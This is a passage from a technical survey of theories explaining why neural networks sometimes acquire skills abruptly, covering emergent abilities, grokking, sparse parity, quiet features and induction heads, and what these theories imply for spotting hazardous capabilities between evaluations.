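# Theories of sudden skill acquisition in neural networks, and what they predict for hazardous capabilities

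## What counts as a sudden gain in skill?

Neural networks sometimes acquire a skill over a short stretch of training, or over a modest increase in size, after a long stretch in which tests detect almost none of it. One theory explains this by treating a network's knowledge as a collection of indivisible units, each either learned or not. Others point to the way simple skills combine, to a threshold in the network's average error, or to the formation of one small mechanism that researchers have observed directly. Much of the practical interest in these theories is in forecasting. If a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a company's computer network without human help, can appear suddenly, tests on today's models may give little warning. Judging whether a theory can provide that warning requires a definition of "sudden", and people who argue about it often mean different things by the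 word.

### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At each training step, the training program gives the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. Developers call this stage pretraining.

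The error on a single token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The error is 0 at *p* = 1, 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, and 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. Pretraining loss is the average of this error over a large amount of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of data (in tokens) or the amount of compute (the total arithmetic operations in training, or FLOP). Compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the three are hard to vary separately. During training, developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, which let researchers later test the model as it was at each of those points. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) use Pythia, a family of small open models with 154 checkpoints per run, closely spaced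 at the start and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

Pretraining loss falls very regularly with scale. A scaling law is an empirical formula for that fall, typically a power law such as *L*(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is a negative exponent. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in *N* cuts the loss by the same proportion. These curves span more than seven orders of magnitude, so a developer can train a few small models and forecast the loss of a far larger one, but cannot tell from that forecast which particular tasks the larger model will be able to do.

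### The 2022 reports of emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made sudden gains in skill a research topic in their own right. It calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. When performance is plotted against scale, it stays near random guessing up to some threshold and then climbs well above it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

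*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) counts 137 abilities in the 2022 catalogue. On a set of arithmetic problems (three-digit addition and subtraction, two-digit multiplication), GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a Google model family, did not improve sharply until 68 billion. The most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suspected that the architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has the same general design, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters, so greater scale was enough without a new architecture.

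Wei and colleagues did not treat an ability's threshold as fixed. On 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better, possibly because of its training data. Their definition also doesn't specify how narrow the rise must be, or fully specify what counts as "larger". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, asks researchers to specify the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule before calling an ability emergent. Changing any of these may change the shape of the curve.

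### Four axes

The first choice is which sequence of models to compare. The finest-grained option is to compare checkpoints from a single model's training run. Researchers can also compare models by the amount of training data. This is equivalent to counting training steps when every step uses new text, but not when text repeats or when researchers train separate models to completion on datasets of different sizes. A third option is to compare finished models of different sizes. The last is to compare successive released models, which differ in parameters, data, compute and training method at once, and often in who made them.

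A sudden gain on one of these axes implies little about the others. Suppose that a skill appears in a single training step, and that larger models reach that step sooner: step 200,000 for a model with 50 million parameters, step 100,000 for one with 100 million, and step 50,000 for one with 200 million. If all three runs stop at step 143,000, the smallest model lacks the skill and the other two have it, so a plot of the skill against model size shows a jump. If the runs continue to step 300,000, all three models have the skill and the plot is flat. The average score on a hundred such skills, each appearing at its own step, may rise gradually with model size even though each skill is acquired suddenly during training.

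A steady gain in skill can also look sudden to users. If a skill improves by ten percentage points with every doubling of compute, and a developer's next release uses 32 times the compute of the last one (five doublings), a score of 20% would rise to 70% between the two products.

Baherwani and colleagues found a real case of the first kind. They trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. One task was to continue a sequence that had already appeared once in the prompt. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied from seed to seed. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, while all ten runs did at both 160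 million and 410 million parameters. So the skill appears abruptly during training, and model size changes the average time it takes to appear and the chance that it appears at all. The tasks were elementary and the models far smaller than today's, and whether complex skills behave the same way is an open question.

Induction heads, small copying mechanisms that form inside neural networks, show even more clearly that a gain can be sudden over training without being sudden across model sizes. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they bring an abrupt change early in training, after which models of different sizes score about the same on the relevant measure.

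Evidence from released models needs the most care. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) orders 19 models by training compute. Their scores stay near zero until a sudden rise between two neighbours, EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B has fewer than half as many parameters, was trained on three times as many tokens, and comes from a different company, so the gap is no evidence that either model learned anything suddenly. Berti and colleagues describe a larger analysis in which Sun and Wang fitted curves to thousands of released models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. But if each family of models jumped at a different size, a curve fitted to all of them together could still be gradual.

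### Four shapes and one measure

Even with the axis fixed, several shapes pass for sudden.

A **true discontinuity** is a jump in performance from one level just below a critical point to another just above it. Physicists call this a first-order transition, as when water boils. Zhao sketches how a network might undergo one, using a landscape with two valleys. One valley represents a network that has memorised its examples, and the other represents a network that has found the underlying rule. The landscape shifts smoothly during training until the second valley becomes deeper than the first, and the favoured state then switches abruptly.

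A **steep S-curve** has no break. It is flat, then rises through a narrow region, then is flat again.

In a **kink**, skill stays flat up to a definite point and then climbs gradually. The threshold results in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) look more like a kink than a break.

A **smooth curve** rises throughout, and its lower part gives some notice of the rest.

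No experiment on a finite network can fully distinguish a discontinuity from a steep enough S-curve. In Zhao's treatment, the curves for finite systems are all smooth, and a discontinuity appears only in the limit of infinite size. Researchers can, however, estimate the width of the transition. The measure used throughout is therefore the factor of scale over which performance goes from 10% to 90% of its final value, or *x*₉₀/*x*₁₀, where *x* is the quantity on the horizontal axis. A discontinuity has a factor of exactly 1. On tests where guessing earns some marks, the percentages refer to the improvement over chance. For example, on a four-option test with a final score of 85%, chance is 25%, so the 10% point is a score of 31% and the 90% point is 79%.

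Three-digit addition is an example. Berti and colleagues, drawing on work by Ganguli and others from 2022, give an accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If 80% is the final value, the 10% point is a score of 8%, which the 13-billion model reaches, and the 90% point is 72%, which is reached somewhere at or before 175 billion. The factor is then at most about 13, and could be much smaller, since there are no models in between. If accuracy would eventually have reached 100%, these three points do not bound the factor. The measure is therefore of limited use while a skill is still improving, because the final value is not yet known. A rise that fits between training steps 50,000 and 51,000 has a factor of at most 1.02, but that factor is measured in training steps rather than model size.

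When the axis is compute, the factor can be roughly converted into calendar time. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold.

| 10%-to-90% factor in compute | Time at 5× per year | Range (6× to 4× per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 weeks | 19 to 25 days |
| 2 | 5 months | 5 to 6 months |
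| 13 | 19 months | 17 to 22 months |
| 100 | 34 months | 31 to 40 months |

These times assume that compute alone drives the skill and that the frontier advances evenly. Better data and training methods can shorten them. The measure also only partly captures a kink, which can have a large factor and still begin without warning.

### The scoring objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose the probability of getting each token right improves steadily with scale, from 50% to 80% to 95%. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, gives no partial credit, and errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test with a hundred questions will probably record the 0.1% as zero, so the skill seems to appear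 suddenly even though accuracy per token improved steadily. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had hand-labelled in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that counts wrong tokens, the curves became much smoother.

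In their formula, loss per token is (*N*/*c*)^α, so accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)^α). Accuracy reaches 10% when *L*(*N*/*c*)^α equals 2.30 and 90% when it equals 0.105. The ratio of these values is about 22 for any *L*, so the 10%-to-90% factor in model size is 22^(1/|α|), or roughly 480 for α = −0.5. Under this formula, longer answers shift the rise towards larger networks without making it narrower on a logarithmic axis. They also add a long flat stretch before the rise, which is much of the reason the curve looks sudden.

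The objection has force, but it does not explain every sudden gain. Berti and colleagues point to tasks, such as modular arithmetic and transliteration, where a sharp rise remained under partial credit. They also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good test of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong token but is off by 7,000. More importantly, the theories examined here predict a jump that appears even under continuous scoring. If something in the network changes abruptly, as they propose, the probability of the right answer should change abruptly too, as it does in the Pythia runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, likewise report that runs split into successes and failures even under continuous scores.

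### Why the width of a jump matters for safety

A hazardous capability, such as autonomous cyberattack or help with biological weapons, is one that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted in unintended ways. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge as unpredictably as skills do. Developers assess these capabilities at intervals, so a jump could occur between two assessments.

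The chance that no test falls within a capability's rise depends on how much compute the rise takes relative to the gap between tests. Suppose a developer tests each time compute has grown fourfold. If a capability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete over a 13-fold increase in compute, at least one test must show an intermediate score. If it does so over a twofold increase, there is about an even chance that no test will. Continuous scores help because they can register progress while the pass rate is still zero. The pass rate still matters, because an attacker trying to take control of a network fails whether the break-in stops at the first step or the last.

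Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell whether a skill appeared suddenly halfway through the training run or developed gradually over months. Theories about sudden learning within a run are therefore relevant to this danger only if they also imply a sharp rise in skill from one tested model to the next.

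## Why would training produce a skill all at once?

Each training step changes a network's parameters only slightly, so it isn't obvious why a skill would stay near zero for thousands of steps and then rise quickly. One cause appears even in a model with two parameters, which is small enough to solve by hand.

### Two weights that speed each other up

Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in proportion to its gradient, a measure of how strongly the error responds to that parameter. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight θ, and the correct multiplier is *s*. If the error is ½(*s* − θ)², the gradient is proportional to the remaining gap, *s* − θ. The weight therefore moves fastest at the start and slows down as it approaches the target, so learning has no initial plateau.

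Suppose the input passes through two weights, *a* and then *b*, so the model multiplies it by *ab*. Weight *a* moves at a rate proportional to *b*(*s* − *ab*), and weight *b* at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *ab*). If both start close to zero, both barely move, because the speed of each depends on the size of the other. Any growth in *a* speeds up *b*, which speeds up *a*. Nam, Lee and colleagues call this the dynamical feedback principle in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025), and argue that it explains sudden gains in skill and several other puzzles about deep networks.

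The exact solution is older. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear step between them. Such a network can compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, but it learns quite differently, because its layers multiply one another. Under suitable starting conditions, its learning splits into independent parts called modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and has a strength *u* = *ab* that training drives towards a target *s*, the strength of that link in the data. If *a* and *b* start equal,

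d*u*/d*t* = (2/τ) *u*(*s* − *u*),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate (the setting that scales every step). Growth is proportional both to what the network has already learned, *u*, and to what remains, *s* − *u*. The solution is an S-curve:

*u*(*t*)/*s* = 1/(1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1)e^(−*rt*)), with *r* = 2*s*/τ,

where *u*₀ is the strength at the start. Stronger links have a larger *r*, so the network learns them sooner.

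Suppose the target is 1,000 times the starting strength. The mode is at 0.1% of its target when training begins, 1% at *rt* = 2.3, 10% at 4.7, 50% at 6.9 and 90% at 9.1. The "sudden" rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes almost as long as the wait before it. During the plateau, *u* is already growing at a constant percentage rate, so going from 0.1% to 1% takes about as long as going from 1% to 10%, but both look flat on a graph with a linear scale.

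Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations of two networks on a task with 32 input patterns. One was a linear network with small random starting weights, and the other had a nonlinear hidden layer. The curves roughly matched in both cases, though the researchers expected the fit for nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

### How sharp can the curve be?

In the two-layer formula, the factor by which training time grows between 10% and 90% of the target strength depends only on *s*/*u*₀. Smaller starting weights lower this factor because they lengthen the wait before the rise but not the rise itself, which always takes 4.4 units of *rt*. The factor falls slowly, and *s* would have to be about 10²⁰ times *u*₀ to bring it down to 1.1.

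Depth matters much more. Saxe and colleagues also derived the growth equation for any number of layers, and wrote that "learning explodes rapidly" once a mode is strong enough. Solving that equation for a few depths gives the following factors in training time.

| Layers of weights | Factor if *s*/*u*₀ = 1,000 | Factor if *s*/*u*₀ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
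| Limit of infinite depth | 1.013 | 1.00001 |

None of these is a true discontinuity, but the last two rows would look like one to almost anyone. Feedback between layers can therefore produce very sharp rises in principle, but the two-layer version, which researchers have tested most directly on separate skills, produces only moderate ones.

That test comes from Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They trained small networks on a mixture of five puzzles of the same type, some much more common in the training data than others, and treated each puzzle as a skill with its own S-curve. In their version, *r* = 2ηPB²S, where η is the learning rate, P is the share of training examples that involve the skill, S is the target strength and B² is a constant. The constant adjusts for the fact that a real network must first discover each skill,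 while the idealised model has it built in and only has to scale it up. They fitted B² = 1/22 on a network that learned a single skill. With that one fitted value, the formula predicted roughly when each of the five skills would appear in a two-layer network trained on all of them.

Both the wait and the rise are proportional to 1/P. A skill that is ten times rarer begins to appear ten times later and then takes ten times as long to develop. Its factor is the same, so rare skills appear later but no more suddenly. The trained networks started to gain each skill at about the time the formula predicted but took longer to finish, because several neurons contributed to each skill and some lagged behind.

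As model size grows, by contrast, rarer skills should appear more sharply. In the version that Nam and colleagues fitted to model size, each skill needs four hidden neurons, and the network assigns them to the most common skills first. The fifth skill then goes from 10% to 90% as the hidden layer grows from 16.4 to 19.6 neurons, a factor of 1.2. For the hundredth skill, the factor would be only 1.008, because the same four neurons would be added to a much larger network. Real networks followed this rule only loosely. Results varied a lot between runs, and some networks used neurons for rare skills before they had finished with common ones.

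These factors affect how likely a developer is to miss a skill's rise when testing. Suppose a developer trains each new model for twice as long as the last, tests only finished models, and changes nothing else. If a skill follows the two-layer curve, with a factor of 1.93, the chance that no test falls within its rise is about 5%. With the three-layer factor of 1.25, the chance is about 68%.

The feedback also depends on the layers' relative sizes at the start of training. If one layer begins much larger than the other, the large layer hardly changes and the small one learns almost as a single layer would, without a plateau. Nam, Lee and colleagues attribute this to layer imbalance. The plateau therefore depends partly on how engineers set up the network, and the same skill could develop gradually under a different setup.

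### A task with no partial credit

In the S-curve model, a sensitive enough score would detect the early growth, because *u* directly affects the output. On some other tasks, early progress is much harder to detect from the output. The standard example is sparse parity, which *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) used to study sudden learning.

Each example is a string of *n* random bits. The label depends on *k* of them, always in the same positions, and records whether the number of ones among those *k* bits is odd or even. Nobody tells the network which positions matter. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3 there are 19,600 possible sets of positions, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss. Only the complete set works. (Reinforcement learning that rewards nothing short of full success poses a similar problem.)

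Many kinds of network nevertheless learned the task, including two-layer networks, single neurons with unusual response functions, and small transformers (the architecture behind modern language models). In most cases the loss stayed flat for a long time and then fell quickly. Loss is a continuous score, so the scoring objection does not apply.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network tries out positions at random until it gets lucky. In a random search, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials none finished much earlier than was typical. Runs with the same starting weights but different training examples finished at similar times, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine the timing. If the search were random, a wider network would amount to many searches in parallel, but widening the network did not speed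 up learning as much as that would predict.

Progress instead accumulates slowly. At the start of training, the average gradient on the weights attached to the relevant bits differs slightly in size from the gradient on the others. For a simple neuron whose weights all start at 1, Barak and colleagues proved that the difference is of order *n*^(−(*k*−1)/2), or around 1/50 for the example above. Noise may hide this difference in a single batch of examples, but over many steps the relevant weights grow larger than the others. The network's answers stay at chance until those weights are large enough to act together.

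So they looked for a progress measure, a quantity that rises steadily while visible performance is still flat. They tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew throughout the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained the same network on random labels, where there was nothing to learn.

They also proved that the plateau can take up nearly all of the training time. In a simplified network that multiplies *k* sums together, with *k* of at least 3, the share of training time spent going from 51% accuracy to perfect accuracy approaches zero as *n* grows. For *k* = 4, that share falls at least as fast as 1/*n*. As in the table above, this happens because a product of many small factors stays small for longer than a product of two, then grows faster.

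The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 neurons and a polynomial response function, error on the same task began to fall immediately, roughly in a straight line.

### Grokking

In sparse parity, the network usually saw fresh examples at every step. Another kind of delay can appear when a network trains repeatedly on a small fixed set of examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) found that networks trained on small sets of algorithmic problems could go from chance to perfect accuracy on unseen problems long after they had fitted the training examples. This delayed improvement, which the paper called grokking, came later when the training set was smaller.

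The best-understood case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues taught a one-layer transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) and then rose to nearly 100%.

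They then worked out how the finished network does the addition:

1. It turns each number, *a* and *b*, into positions on several circles, in the form of sines and cosines of 2π*ka*/113 and 2π*kb*/113. The main network used five values of *k*: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It combines these using the standard trigonometric identities, which gives the sine and cosine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b*)/113.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113) and adds up the results for the five values of *k*. When *c* is correct, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong *c* they partly cancel, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

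The evidence for this account is strong. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, and removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%.

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could go back through the training run and measure how much of it existed at each point. They used two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when they keep only the five frequencies in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when they delete those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them. Training fell into three phases:

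- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fitted the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rose and restricted loss started to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stayed flat. The network was moving from memorised answers to the general method.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Test loss dropped suddenly as the network discarded what it had memorised.

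The cleanup happens because of weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter a little at each step. Memorised answers need larger weights than the general method does, so weight decay pushes the network towards the general method once that method works. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not grok. Test loss dropped during the cleanup phase, so the general method was largely in place before test accuracy improved, and the training time at the end of the drop was at most about 1.5 times the training time at its start.

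It is less clear how much of this carries over to other settings. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that networks learn different mechanisms for the same addition task under different training settings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposes simpler progress measures, but different ones suit addition and multiplication. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method with no layers of this sort, so feedback between layers can't be the whole explanation. The delay is also easy to add or remove. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks.

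Grokking in the strict sense also depends on limited data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, the gap between training and test loss disappeared. But both losses still fell sharply after a delay, so a plateau followed by a sudden gain does not require memorisation.

### Quiet features

Naidu, Wang and colleagues studied such plateaus directly in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025). They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and several kinds of graph search, and showed each network each example at most once. On six of the tasks, the lowest loss they could reach with a given amount of compute fell slowly or hardly at all over a wide range of compute, then fell steeply. They saw similar drops when they varied only the amount of data, and also within single training runs. The gains were therefore sudden both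 during training and from one finished model to another, even though they were measured with a continuous score.

Naidu and colleagues used probes to find out what the networks were learning in the meantime. A probe is a simple statistical model used to test whether a chosen piece of information can be read from a network's internal activity. In binary addition, for example, the correct digit depends on whether there is a 1 to carry from the previous column. Probes could detect carries, in at least some positions, in networks whose loss had barely changed. The researchers called such information "quiet features", in contrast to "loud features", which appear as the loss falls.

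A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also erased features and measured how much the loss rose. Erasing the carry in 16-bit addition raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction of the network's activity made almost no difference. For breadth-first search (a way of exploring a graph level by level), erasing the list of points still to visit raised the loss from 0.001 to 0.13. Erasing information about the next digit of the first number had no effect in 16-bit addition but raised the loss a great deal in the 32-bit version.

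These experiments support the idea that parts of a skill can exist before the skill works, but less firmly than the study of modular addition does. The erasure tests used addition networks that had already mastered the task, so they show that a trained network relies on carries, but not whether these are the same carries that probes found during the plateau. Many quiet features also became harder to detect after the loss fell, which may mean that the networks in the larger runs came to use another method. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the plateau arises because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting some carries right helps little until the other parts are in place. This fits the results for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, where there was no plateau for lists of eight numbers but one appeared as the lists got longer.

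### Gradual inside, abrupt outside

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this sudden. Nanda and colleagues describe grokking as gradual learning followed by the removal of memorised answers, "rather than being a sudden shift". Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer on modular arithmetic. In *Grokking*, they call the change in its internal organisation a "discontinuous leap", but they also report that its internal structure was already changing while its accuracy was flat, which fits poorly with that phrase. Much of their analysis compares just four points in training (steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), so a leap is hard to tell apart from a change that took several thousand steps.

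For anyone who relies on tests to judge what a model can do, a steep rise in the score is a sudden gain, even if the network changed gradually inside. For example, a network that is 90% of the way to a working method for addition still gets the sums wrong.

Some quantity inside the network nearly always changes smoothly, because gradient descent moves parameters in small steps, so finding one is not very informative. In the two-layer model, for example, the logarithm of *u*/(*s* − *u*) rises in a straight line throughout training. Such a quantity is useful for forecasting only if someone could measure it during the plateau, without already knowing the outcome of training.

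The progress measures differ in how much someone must already know about the solution to use them. To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues needed the five frequencies from the finished network. The probes for quiet features required less hindsight, but Naidu and colleagues still had to know which intermediate steps a correct algorithm would use. The weight-movement measure for sparse parity needs neither, so anyone with the checkpoints could calculate it during a run. But it works there because the network has only one thing to learn. A language model learns thousands of skills at once, so its weights are always moving, and their movement alone would not show which skill was about to appear.

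## What do induction heads show about sudden learning?

Induction heads form in ordinary language models trained on ordinary text, whereas most of the networks in the previous section learned a single artificial puzzle. They are the best-understood case of sudden learning in language models because researchers know how they work, have recorded them forming in dozens of models, and have interfered with their parts during training.

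### How the circuit works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in a text, and each layer adds to those numbers. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, the head gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, and brings in information from them in proportion to these weights, which make up its attention pattern. A weight is large when a vector computed at the current position (the query) matches a vector computed at the position being weighted (the key).

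Suppose the text so far is *Ada Quill met Tom and Ada*, with one token per word. The induction circuit predicts *Quill* as follows:

1. In an early layer, a **previous-token head** puts nearly all its weight on the position just before the current one. At *Quill*, it adds the information that the preceding token was *Ada*. At *met*, it adds that the preceding token was *Quill*, and so on.
2. In a later layer, the **induction head** computes a query from the second *Ada* and compares it with keys that contain the information from step 1. The position that matches is *Quill*, because *Ada* came before it.
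3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which makes *Quill* a more probable next token.

The second head depends on what the first one added, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this. The circuit works even for random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it does not rely on memorised phrases.

### The phase change

For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models up to one with 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th.

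Early in training, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15. It then rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. Loss is a logarithm, so a gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. The rise happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for the large models.

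Induction heads also appeared in the same window, and the overall loss curve, which otherwise flattened steadily, had a small bump. When the researchers tracked the loss on 10,000 individual tokens, they found that the models' predictions began to change in a sharply different direction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" came before "Dursley". A mechanism that copies whatever followed a word earlier in the text would produce both effects.

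None of this happened in one-layer models, which can't form the circuit. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues modified some models so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes step 1 unnecessary. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads after training eliminated almost all in-context learning.

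The evidence for large models is weaker because the researchers had no such removal experiments for their full-scale models and relied mainly on the shared timing. They also raised the possibility that this is when a model learns to combine heads from different layers in general, and that induction heads are only one result. More recent work by Yin and Steinhardt, which Aoyama and colleagues cite, attributes learning from worked examples in the prompt to a different set of heads. Induction heads are therefore a well-supported example of a sudden gain in copying, but it is less certain that they explain everything people call in-context learning.

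The width of the change is also less certain than it looks, because the full-scale models had only about 15 snapshots each, spaced at doublings of the number of training steps. A rise from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens spans one doubling, so the true rise could be narrower. The small models had a snapshot every 50 steps, and their change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. A factor of two is close to the 1.93 of the two-layer S-curve, although Olsson and colleagues chose their window from the slope of the score rather than its 10% and 90% points.

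Model size hardly affected the final score. Larger models predicted better throughout a passage, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so both losses used to calculate the score were lower by about the same amount.

### Why the parts arrive together

If each part of the circuit is useful only once the others work, the feedback described in the previous section should produce a plateau and then a fast rise. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by supplying some of the parts ready-made.

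Researchers trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the network had to give its label. Labels were assigned at random for each sequence, so the network could find the answer only by looking back at the labeled characters. With five possible labels, accuracy first settled at 50%, because the network was choosing between the two labels in the sequence. It then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

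The researchers then "clamped" parts of the circuit, fixing their activity from the start of training at the values a working circuit would produce, and let the rest of the network learn. They used only one induction head to keep the results easy to interpret.

| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 training steps |
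| Attention to the previous token only | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Phase change lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step and copying | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Previous-token step and matching | Smooth exponential fall, no plateau |

Singh and colleagues concluded that the phase change comes from learning three parts together: the previous-token step, matching and copying. They got similar curves from a simple model that multiplies three quantities. When two of the three were fixed at their final values, the third improved smoothly from the start.

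Researchers often use attention to the previous token as a progress measure for induction heads. But giving a network perfect previous-token attention hardly changed how it learned, because it still had to learn to pass the information forward. So a quantity that rises before a skill appears may not determine when the skill appears.

Adding more kinds of character to the data slowed only matching, and adding more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the whole circuit. Any one of the second layer's eight heads could learn the task alone, but the network learned somewhat faster with all eight.

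A burst of unusually helpful text does not seem to trigger the sudden appearance of induction heads. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to these heads and found them spread evenly through training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in the 100 training steps around their emergence. High-influence examples from before or after those steps also worked as substitutes. These results fit a gradual build-up that becomes visible only once enough of the circuit works.

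### Learning where to attend

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found a more specific bottleneck. In their main task, a network received 16 numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17 (the remainder after dividing by 17). The network had one layer and one attention head, and was trained on new examples at every step. Its loss plateaued, then fell quickly.

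The share of attention that went to the right positions rose from near zero to about 0.8 over training, much more gradually than accuracy did. It was already rising noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

They then scaled the attention on the correct positions during training. Multiplying it by ten made the network learn sooner, and reducing it to a half or a fifth kept the network on the plateau longer. When they started a new network with the attention weights of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. It remained when they instead copied the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) or the layers that process each position separately. For this task, then, the slow part was learning where to attend.

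The network could do part of the task during the plateau. It quickly learned to give the first number of the answer, which only required copying the first number of the input, but the rest of its output tended to repeat a single token. On multi-digit addition, the part learned early was the leading digit of the sum. A test that scored each part of the answer would have detected this partial skill, but it would not have shown how close the network was to learning the rest.

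### A first-order transition

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derived a stronger kind of suddenness for the previous-token step. It studied a network with one layer and one head that must output, at each position, the token that came before it. The theory predicts which attention pattern is most probable after training on a given number of sequences, based on the fit to the examples and a preference for small weights. It does not follow training step by step.

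They describe the pattern with two order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a number that distinguishes one state of a material from another, as density distinguishes water from steam. Here, one measures how evenly the head spreads its attention over the sequence, and the other measures how strongly it concentrates on the previous token. Spreading attention evenly gives the network information about which tokens the sequence contains but not their order, so the task requires the head to concentrate on the previous token.

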